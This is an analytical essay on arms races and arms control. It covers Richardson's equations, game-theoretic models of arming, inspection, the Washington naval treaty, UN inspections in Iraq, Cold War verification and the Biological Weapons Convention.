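In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He first had to redefine x as threats minus co-operation, to account for the trade, travel and correspondence that continued between the two alliances. He assumed that co-operation was constant and that the alliances were equal in their reactions and damping. Under these assumptions, the equations predict that the yearly rise in the four countries' combined budget, plotted against the budget itself, will fall on a straight line.

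Richardson plotted the annual increase in the two alliances' combined arms budget against the budget itself, and the points fell very nearly on a straight line. The line had a slope of about 0.73 a year and reached zero at a budget of about £195 million, slightly less than the £199 million the alliances spent in 1909. Richardson took the £195 million to be the level of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset.

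| Year | Combined budget (£ million) | Amount above £195 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

A slope of 0.73 implies that the excess slightly more than doubled each year. The slope is an estimate of k − α, and because it is positive, the stability condition fails. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as "incredulous about the marvelously good fit".

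There are good reasons to share his doubt. The line is based on only four points, taken from five budgets. The budgets rose unevenly, with Germany's falling slightly between 1909 and 1911 and then growing by half in two years. Germany accounted for more than half of the combined increase in the final year, the year of a single large army law. The four countries do not include Britain, although Germany was building a fleet against it at the time. Taken literally, the line implies that if the four governments had spent £5 million less in 1909, their budgets would have begun to fall on their own.

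More generally, Smith notes that quite different causes can produce the same curve. Budgets can grow exponentially because each country's arms industry and generals push for more, regardless of what anyone abroad does, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Later researchers fitted the equations to many other rivalries and found little evidence that rivals reacted to each other in a stable way. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but that pattern seemed to break down around the time both became nuclear powers.

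The equations also leave out choice and foresight. Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A nation in his model cannot foresee that its next battleship will provoke two more, so it cannot hold back for that reason. Churchill tried to make German planners think this way with his rule of two ships for one. In effect he was announcing Britain's reaction strength in advance, hoping Germany would see no point in building. Richardson's *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951) includes a term for submissiveness, which allows for the possibility that arms overawe a rival as well as provoke it. He warned there that treating large groups in this way was a caricature.

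### How arming spreads from type to type

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how people who do stop to think may still attack each other out of fear. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling's formal model of this fear relied on false alarms.

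Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, rebuilt the argument on doubt about what the other side wants. As in *The Hobbesian Trap*, two leaders choose once whether to acquire new weapons, each knowing only its own cost of arming. That cost, c, can include political and moral costs as well as money. The leader choosing the row receives:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
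| **Hold back** | 0 | −d |
| **Arm** | μ − c | −c |

Here μ is the gain from being the only one with the new weapons, and d is the loss from being the only one without them. A leader with a cost below μ arms whatever the rival does. All others would hold back if they were sure that the rival would, so two of them who knew each other's costs would be in a stag hunt. Every leader's cost is below d, so all of them would arm against a rival who was certain to. (In the earlier example from *The Hobbesian Trap*, a quarter of leaders had costs too high to arm in any circumstances, and arming stopped at half.)

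If p is the probability that the rival arms, a leader gains by arming when

c < (1−p)μ + pd.

Let d be 1.25 and μ be 0.05, so that the right side is 0.05 + 1.2p, and let costs be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. One leader in twenty has a cost below 0.05 and will arm regardless. Everyone knows this, so p is at least 0.05, and leaders with costs up to 0.11 now gain by arming too. That makes p at least 0.11, so leaders with costs up to 0.18 also arm. The threshold then rises to 0.27, 0.37, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.83, and then passes 1. Every leader arms, although all of them would have been better off if no one had, and 95 percent would have held back if they had been sure their rival would.

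Baliga and Sjöström give a condition for when this happens. Write F(c) for the share of leaders with a cost of c or less. Arming is certain, however small μ may be, if

**F(c)d ≥ c for all c.**

To see why, suppose every leader with a cost below c has armed. The leader with the next-lowest cost faces an armed rival with probability F(c), so holding back carries an expected loss of F(c)d. If that loss is at least as large as the cost of arming, this leader arms too, because μ adds a small extra reason. When this condition holds at every c, arming spreads to every leader. It does hold when costs are evenly spread, because F(c) then equals c and the expected loss is 1.25c, which is greater than c.

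If the average cost stays at 0.5 but costs follow a Beta(4,4) distribution, a bell-shaped curve between 0 and 1, only about one leader in 5,000 has a cost below 0.05. Adding the risk of meeting such a leader raises the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0502, which brings in almost no one else, so the spread stops. The condition fails by a wide margin, since at a cost of 0.3, for instance, F(c)d is only 0.16. An equilibrium therefore exists in which almost no one arms. Universal arming is also still an equilibrium, and which of the two occurs depends on what leaders expect. If they came to think that a rival was more than about 29 percent likely to arm, the same reasoning would lead all of them to arm.

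### Why the low-cost tail matters more than the variance

Baliga and Sjöström's condition for an arms race depends on how many leaders have low costs. They show that it fails when nearly all leaders have about the same cost, but a wider spread of types does not necessarily cause an arms race. Two more distributions with the same average of 0.5 show that the number of leaders with low costs does not always rise with the variance.

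| Distribution of costs | Standard deviation | Share with a cost below 0.05 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,4) | 0.17 | 0.02% | Restraint is possible |
| 45% just below 0.69, the rest evenly between 0 and 0.69 | 0.23 | 4% | Everyone arms |
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 5% | Everyone arms |
| Half between 0.1 and 0.2, half between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.35 | none | Restraint is possible |

The last distribution has the widest spread, yet restraint can survive in it because no leader has a cost low enough to start arming. Even if one leader in a hundred had a cost below 0.05, the threshold would rise only to 0.062, well short of the first group at 0.1. The second distribution has a narrower spread than the even one, but its leaders' costs rise without a gap from the most aggressive leader upwards.

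Threat variance therefore does harm when it means that a rival could be very aggressive and is fairly likely to be somewhat aggressive. Doubt about whether a rival is peaceful or extremely peaceful does not start a race. A government that wants restraint would do better to rule out the worst suspicions about itself than to give precise information about its intentions.

Two rivals may avoid an arms race if just one leader's cost of arming is public knowledge. Baliga and Sjöström point out that arming cannot spread in that case, because it spreads through each side's doubts about the other. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a leader known to have a cost above 0.11 can hold back, and the rival will then arm only if its own cost is below 0.05. Neither side would arm in about 85 percent of pairings, whereas everyone arms when both costs are secret.

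### What talk can achieve

Suppose each leader can send a free, nonbinding message before deciding whether to arm. The obvious objection to this cheap talk is that every leader wants the rival to hold back, whatever the leader's own plans, so everyone should send the most soothing message available and no one should believe it. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that the simplest remedy, in which all leaders with low arming costs admit to being hawks and all others claim to be doves, would still end with everyone arming.

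They found another arrangement that works. It has three groups. Leaders with the lowest costs, the very tough, call themselves doves and then arm. Leaders with somewhat higher costs, the fairly tough, call themselves hawks. The rest, the normal types, call themselves doves and hold back if the rival does the same. The outcomes are:

| | Very tough rival ("dove") | Fairly tough rival ("hawk") | Normal rival ("dove") |
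|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough ("dove")** | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough leader arms |
| **Fairly tough ("hawk")** | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Normal ("dove")** | Only the very tough leader arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

When two leaders both call themselves hawks, neither arms, because each can infer that the other is not tough enough to arm against a peaceful rival. Very tough leaders call themselves doves because that gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Normal leaders do the same because they also want to keep the rival from arming, and calling themselves hawks would draw them into more races. Fairly tough leaders care most about matching the rival's choice. They call themselves hawks because, although this provokes more rivals into arming, they always know whether the rival will arm.

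If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and d and μ are the same as before, the groups divide at costs of about 0.19 and 0.36. A leader with a cost of 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.21 from saying "hawk", 0.22 from saying "dove" and then arming, and 0.28 from saying "dove" and then trusting other doves, so "hawk" is narrowly the best choice.

The messages restore restraint by separating out the fairly tough leaders, through whom arming would otherwise have spread to the normal types. Once the fairly tough have identified themselves, a leader who hears "dove" knows that the rival is either normal or very tough.

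In this example, neither side arms in about 44 percent of pairings, compared with none when leaders cannot talk. In another 24 percent, a very tough leader arms alone against a normal one who trusted the message. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance that neither side arms approaches 100 percent as the gain from arming alone, μ, shrinks to zero, but it rises slowly. Cutting μ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the chance from 44 to 65 percent, and cutting μ to 0.001 raises it to 86 percent. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and talk has no effect.

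Talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because every leader would arm even against a rival sure to hold back, whatever the rival said. The only reason to send the less soothing message was to learn the rival's plans. Leaders no longer need to know those plans, so they all send the same message, and it carries no information. Baliga and Sjöström add that a large advantage from striking first can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Talk also can't prevent Schelling's false alarms, because a faulty warning system stays faulty after both sides have explained themselves.

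Talk by outsiders can do harm. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, models an extremist who knows one leader's type and sends a public message before the two leaders act. An extremist who wants that leader to be aggressive sends a provocation, which makes the rival expect aggression and respond in kind. This gives the first leader a reason to be aggressive. The extremist provokes only when the leader is a moderate who would otherwise have held back, so even silence makes the rival more suspicious. Every type of leader on both sides would be better off without the extremist.

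Baliga and Sjöström interpret the naval holiday as an instance of their model. They describe Churchill as a sincere dove, ready to arm only if the other side did not appear peaceful, and say the Germans responded as hawks. Their example of a very tough leader posing as a dove is Hitler, who accepted a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's in the naval agreement of 1935.

The German reply of 1912 to 1914 fits the model less well than it seems to. If Tirpitz was determined to build regardless of what Britain did, the model implies that he should have welcomed the holiday and gone on building. Instead, he openly refused it. One reason is that even pretending to accept might have prevented him from building his ships. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912, and Maurer shows that Tirpitz feared the proposal would strengthen them.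 The pretence also would not have lasted long, because Britain could see the German yards.

### Fewer types, more rounds

Arming spreads this way only if there are leaders of every degree of toughness. In 1997 the political scientist Andrew Kydd published a model of the same kind of spiral with only two sorts of state, greedy ones that want war and security seekers that want peace. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that arming does not spread in that case. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm, and there are no intermediate types to frighten them. With the numbers used above, a security seeker whose cost is 0.5 would arm only if it saw at least a 37.5 percent chance that its rival was greedy. Kydd's states also act more than once, so a security seeker can show that it wants peace by holding back where a greedy state would have armed.

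The strength of this objection depends on what real governments are like. Private costs of arming probably vary by degrees, since they depend on budgets, coalitions and a leader's own convictions. But a long chain of reasoning works only if each side follows it through and is sure that the other will too. In the worked example, it took nine steps before the last leader chose to arm. If governments had reasoned only two or three steps ahead, most types of leader would not have armed.

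Repeating the game changes the result more. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) has two states play the Baliga–Sjöström game repeatedly, and after each round each state can see what the other did. Pacifist states never arm, the most aggressive states arm at once, and the rest follow GRIM. Each state now also fears setting off a race with a rival that had no plans to arm.

Suppose costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gain from arming alone is 0.2, the loss from being left behind is 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.9. States with costs above 0.8 are the pacifists. Half of all states arm if the game is played once, but only about 6 percent arm at the start if it goes on indefinitely. That is fewer than the 20 percent that would gain by arming alone in a single round, so even some aggressive states hold back. Balsgaard suggests this explains why so few countries have acquired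 nuclear weapons.

Pacifists make restraint harder to keep in this version. If the loss from being left behind falls to 0.6, states with costs above 0.6 become pacifists, and their share doubles to 40 percent. When the game is played once, this lowers the share of states that arm from a half to a third. When the game is repeated, the share rises from 6 percent to 11 percent, because an aggressive state is now more likely to meet a rival that will never retaliate.

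### Whether fear drove the German side

In both of Baliga and Sjöström's models, as in Richardson's, arms races result largely from mutual fear. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, similarly argues that German fear of Russian rearmament and British fear of the German fleet contributed heavily to the outbreak and spread of the First World War. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine disputes that fear of falling behind drove Germany's decisions in 1914, and traces the arms race to the strategies that the great powers had chosen.

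There is little evidence that fear originally motivated Germany's naval buildup. Bönker traces the fleet to an earlier ambition for world power, and until well after 1906 British naval planners were more concerned with France and Russia than with Germany. Once the race began, national pride, party politics and shipbuilders' interests became involved on both sides. Successive German chancellors wanted an agreement with Britain, but Tirpitz could block it. Models that assume one leader on each side cannot represent this division. Germany had little reason not to arm because Tirpitz held the veto, and reassuring the chancellor did not change that.

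Fear is a more plausible explanation for the arms race on land than for the one at sea. Stevenson considers action and reaction the most applicable of the usual explanations, though he says it cannot explain how a spiral starts. He thinks this one most likely began with Russia's army reorganization of 1910, which made mobilization faster. Its designers wanted an army that could operate in any direction, and they stationed its peacetime forces further from the German border, but Germany and Austria-Hungary focused on the faster mobilization. After a confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911, Germany shifted its spending priority from battleships to the army. A war in the Balkans then led to the German army law of 1913, and France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three.

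Confidential files from these years show that governments wanted to deter attack, to do better in the next crisis and, increasingly, to win if war came. Stevenson doubts that German leaders built up their land forces with a settled plan to start a general war. But by 1914 they could see that their military position would worsen. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had told the chancellor that the army was in a relatively strong position. French reforms would take effect by 1916, and by 1917 or 1918 new railways would bring Russian troops to the front up to 30 percent faster. Germany, already in deficit, would struggle to pay for another round of rearmament.

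A leader who expects to be weaker in three years has a reason to fight now, even if the rival's intentions are clear. Neither Richardson's equations nor the game of private costs includes this motive. Churchill's holiday would not have removed it either, because it would have paused battleship building while the German general staff was worried about Russian railways.

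## Naval limits after 1922 and weapons inspections in Iraq

In February 1922, eight years after Churchill's last failed attempt to arrange a naval holiday, five naval powers agreed to one in a treaty signed in Washington. With a few exceptions, they would start no new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers, and a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on smaller warships.

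Neither treaty provided for inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes officials of the time on why nobody thought them necessary. As before 1914, spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship for years before it was ready. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. A spy might miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the Admiralty considered that a marginal problem. Nor could anyone pass off a battleship as a merchant vessel, because only warships had heavy armour and large guns, and yards built them by a different process (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). The long construction time also gave rivals a long response window, the time in which they could still answer a violation.

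The limits restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s. Governments spent less on large warships for over a decade but kept buying other arms. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw from the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of naval limits to political change in Japan and Germany. Verification does little to preserve limits on battleships once a rival has openly decided to build more.

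### Why armies and air forces escaped

The same governments also discussed limits on land and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so counting forces from outside was not enough to verify limits. Inspectors could have verified them, as they had in Germany, where the Treaty of Versailles put disarmament under Allied supervision. Both the British and the French thought that this supervision worked.

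France wanted inspections in any wider agreement because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was staying weak. Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have discovered that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the Admiralty thought the shortages acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them. Britain had also promised at Locarno in 1925 to help France against a German attack, and a French inspector who saw the shortages might have stopped believing the promise. American officials similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

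An inspection that shows whether a state is keeping its pledge may also reveal the state's weaknesses to its rival. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In conference transcripts and cabinet papers, they found little support for another explanation for the pattern, that governments limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. Governments did argue over which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the ones it relied on most as defensive.

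The powers could have avoided the trade-off by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, because spies would easily have noticed a violation. But they were not willing to give up lorries for the sake of arms control.

### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors entered Iraq to find and dismantle its chemical and biological weapons and a nuclear programme that had come very close to producing a bomb. Iraq hid parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one for years, and outsiders discovered them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

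The inspectors never convinced the United States that Iraq had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed them to protect Saddam's life. The United States was running a covert campaign to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed to question the staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam.

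On captured audiotapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. By 2002, American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence of continuing weapons programmes, but this did not reassure them because Iraq had concealed its earlier work so well.

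The evidence does not fully support Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that thorough inspection was feasible at modest cost, but that team searched a country under occupation. They also assume that American hostility was largely about weapons. If Washington wanted Saddam gone in any case, a report that Iraq had no banned weapons would not have saved him, and he had good reason to suspect this.

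### When a limit can hold without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors and state B might arm. In each round they divide disputed goods worth 1, and both discount the future by δ. A can offer B a share or start a conflict, which may be a war, a covert campaign or an arms buildup of A's own. If B accepts the offer, it can still invest secretly in arms at a cost of k. If the investment succeeds, which happens with probability λ, B reveals its new weapons to demand better terms. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ.

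With δ at 0.9, the disputed goods are worth 1/(1−δ), or 10, over the whole future. Conflict ends the game and destroys part of that value. Suppose that conflict now would leave A with 6.5 and B with 3, destroying 0.5, and that B could expect 8 if it managed to arm. If λ is 0.1 and k is 0.05, A would rather fight than let B keep trying to arm.

Both would gain from a deal in which B promises not to arm and A rewards it with a larger share. The most that A can add is S, the surplus left after each side has received what it would get with no deal. Here S is 0.5. Write W for B's value once armed, which is 8, and V for its value if A catches and punishes it, which is 3. B will keep its promise if

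δ(V+S) ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1−λ)(τV + (1−τ)(V+S))].

The left side is B's future under the deal. On the right, B pays k and then becomes armed, is caught, or escapes notice and keeps its reward. Collecting terms gives the condition for a deal without inspections:

**δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].**

The left side is now B's expected loss of the reward. B loses it if the investment succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons, or if it fails and A notices. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, less the cost. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.045 + 0.405τ and the right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.40. B therefore holds back only if τ is at least about 0.88.

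That is much more than the 0.11 that was enough in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. B stands to gain 5 from new weapons and only 0.5 from the deal. If the deal saved twice as much, a τ of 0.38 would be enough. If arming had only a 5 percent chance of success each round, the original deal would need a τ of about 0.36. Battleships fit this last case, since no navy could finish one before its rivals heard about it. Iraq was closer to the opposite case, where arming is likely to succeed. It had made chemical and biological weapons before and still had the people who knew how, and American intelligence had already missed much of what it was doing.

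### What inspectors learn besides

Inspections raise the chance of detection from τ to some higher value, τₒ. They may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two conditions. The first is the same inequality as before, with τₒ in place of τ:

**δ[λ + τₒ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].**

If A would now punish cheating by attacking while B is still open to inspection, V and S have to reflect the outcome of that attack. The other condition concerns what each side could get by walking out. Write X for what A can expect from attacking with the help of whatever its inspectors have learned. B's alternative is to expel the inspectors and then arm. Coe and Vaynman's condition, slightly rearranged, is that the two alternatives together must not be worth more than everything there is to share:

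**X + [λW + (1−λ)V − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1−δ).**

In the example, the bracket equals 3.44, so X can be at most 6.56. A could already expect 6.5 without inspections. If inspections raise that by more than about 0.06 (less than 1 percent), no division of the goods will satisfy both sides.

Suppose that A can detect arming half the time on its own, and that each additional 10 percentage points of detection shift a little of the value of conflict from B to A. The room for a deal closes quickly:

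| Value shifted per 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that does not tempt A to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.010 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.012 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.020 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

In the last row every deal fails. Inspections thorough enough to reassure A would also give A a reason to attack B, but B could cheat under any inspections that kept it safe. B may not intend to arm under a deal, but it cannot safely prove that.

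Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however valuable the weapon. This result assumes that rounds are short, so B cannot get far before A reacts. In the example, once B's chance of success in a single round exceeds about 0.11, even certain detection one round later cannot support a deal. A fast enough breakout can therefore prevent a deal even without the trade-off.

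A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and the American penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why the inspected state might not.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Iraq may also have kept outsiders guessing to deter an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites an account in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought his enemies would attack if he did. A country that does have weapons may also prefer to leave doubt. Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons, for example, may deter attack without inviting sanctions.

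In one model of weapons inspections, a big power faces a small one that may be trying to acquire advanced weapons. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that would attack even an armed country, or an opportunist that would attack only if it thought the small power was unarmed. The small power is usually normal, but there is a small chance it is a "crazy" type that might pass weapons to terrorists. Inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing.

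If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed country is exposed to attack by every opportunist, so it tries hard to arm. If it can refuse inspections, opportunists cannot tell whether it is armed, and some leave it alone. Hidden weapons are then useful to a normal country only if someone attacks. Let g be the losses they would prevent in an attack. If k is again the cost of a weapons programme and λ its chance of success, arming is worthwhile only if the chance of attack exceeds k/(λg). For example, if a programme costs 7 and has an even chance of success, and the weapons would prevent losses of 40 in an attack, the chance of attack must exceed 35 percent.

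Whether inspections are worthwhile therefore depends on what weapons cost. If weapons are very expensive, a normal country will not arm even when everyone can see that it is weak, so inspections do no harm. If weapons are cheap, it will probably arm anyway, and an opportunist at least gains from knowing whether it has. At intermediate costs, ambiguity can reduce arming so much that every type of big power is better off without inspections. The small power may still suffer from the ambiguity, because some opportunists will wrongly guess that it is unarmed and attack when inspections would have deterred them.

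In another possible equilibrium, only opportunists demand inspections. Hawks and doves already know whether they will attack, and both would rather the small power did not arm, so both send conciliatory messages. This equilibrium fails if too many of the conciliatory messages come from hawks. In the example, hawks must make up less than 35 percent of hawks and doves combined.

Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation for Iraq's obstruction, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. They cite Koblentz's finding that no evidence corroborates it and a good deal contradicts it. The pattern of obstruction supports their view. Iraq mostly resisted inspections at the palaces and security offices, whereas a leader who wanted everyone to suspect a hidden arsenal could have turned inspectors away from factories and laboratories too. But Saddam could have wanted both to protect secrets and to deter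 attack. If the account of his remarks is right, he feared that being cleared of having banned weapons would itself invite attack, and no improvement in how inspectors handled secrets would have removed that fear.

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) reach a more general result in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*. In their models, two states start with no secrets, each chooses how strong to be, and then they bargain, going to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, states want to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If strength were predictable, a state sure of peace could secretly cut its arms and still get the same terms. Part of the secrecy that inspectors have to overcome may therefore come from the bargaining itself, and would exist even between states with no sensitive sites to protect.

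### The Cold War record

Both superpowers recognized the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. A 1959 Soviet proposal warned that information from inspections might be used against the country that admitted them. For most of the Cold War, the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States made some of these requests insincerely, confident that Moscow would refuse. Moscow did not reject inspections on principle, since it accepted them in Antarctica in 1959.

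Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why the SALT I agreement was reached in 1972, when an attempt to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. The freeze would have required inspections at missile plants, which neither side really wanted. SALT I relied on satellites instead, and it limited launchers because satellites could count launchers but not missiles.

Other differences between the two negotiations complicate this comparison. Vaynman and Volpe examine the same negotiations and give more weight to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar launch pads. By the end of the decade, the missiles were in hardened silos, where no one could mistake them for space rockets. American satellites could already locate Soviet launch sites in 1962, so detection was not the only obstacle. A freeze in 1964 would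 also have locked in an American lead in numbers, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse regardless of verification.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is better evidence, because the records show negotiators weighing inspection against secrecy. The missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place. Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. As an agreement came closer, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States and might learn about stealth technology and radar.

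A narrower inspection solved the problem. The Soviet Union made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, at the same plant as the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart while learning little else. Both governments understood that some violations might still go undetected. The treaty allowed continuous monitoring of one production plant on each side and short-notice visits to other sites. Vaynman and Volpe note that these inspections were to end after a set period, and each side would then rely on its own intelligence.

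### Domestic politics and the reading of risk

Many historians blame domestic politics for the scarcity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves in Washington mostly disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections had carried no risk, both governments could have accepted as much monitoring as the most suspicious faction wanted.

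That is a fair reply to the view that politics alone blocked agreement, but it explains less well why Soviet policy changed in the 1980s. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a discovery that inspections risked only embarrassment. Yet British officials in 1932 had also wanted to hide how weak they were, and Coe and Vaynman count that as a serious security concern. Leaders, rather than the condition of the army, decide whether exposing weakness is a security risk or only an embarrassment, and leaders who want an agreement may find the risks smaller. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, accept that the trade-off depends on each side's understanding of what it must keep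 secret, and that this understanding can change.

Governments sometimes keep a treaty after detecting a violation, whereas the model assumes that detection ends the deal. When the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence, the United States stayed in the treaty and kept negotiating new ones. The two sides resolved the matter only in 1989. A punishment this slow and mild should deter less than the model supposes, but a treaty that survives a violation continues to provide information and limit other arms.

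Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. It catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The book argues that political upheaval in one state can make agreement more likely because it makes the other less sure what to expect. States that had relied on an informal understanding may hedge by writing it down, with light monitoring. If they had instead been nearly certain their rival would cheat, they may now risk an agreement with heavy monitoring.

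To illustrate the second path, suppose that a state gains 4 from a treaty if its rival complies and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 2 but subtract 0.5 whether or not the rival cheats. If the state thinks its rival is 90 percent likely to cheat, it expects to lose 5 without inspections and 1.9 with them, so it signs neither treaty. If upheaval in the rival's capital lowers that estimate to 50 percent, the state still expects to lose 1 without inspections but to gain 0.5 with them. It can then sign a treaty with inspections without believing that its rival has reformed.

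In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying the Iran–Contra scandal and Reagan's falling popularity. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the missile treaty. They roughly coincided with the factory sensor and the change of mind in Moscow, so this case alone cannot show which mattered most.

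### Which technologies make inspection dangerous

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitoring has to be closer when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to look at one thing will see many others.

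| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with no inspectors or closely restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

Inspection is possible even when equipment has both civilian and military uses, as it does in nuclear plants. The same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspecting them reveals little about those forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could assure Moscow that Germany was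 not building a bomb. The later nuclear agreement with Iran similarly provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where weapons-related testing had reportedly taken place.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet side wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that no one could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections it would need might reveal too much.

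Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the same position, because the difference between a civilian and a military system may lie deep in its code. They suggest that governments agree on conduct instead of capabilities, although a state could then respond only after the harm was done. Their forecast rests on a small sample, since only five of the technologies are widely used and have civilian and military versions that are hard to tell apart. One of the five did produce a treaty, the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

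## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

Governments that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins for use as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use, as the UN disarmament office, UNODA, explains in *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It had 140 members at the start of 1997, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* by the International Committee of the Red Cross, and 189 according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

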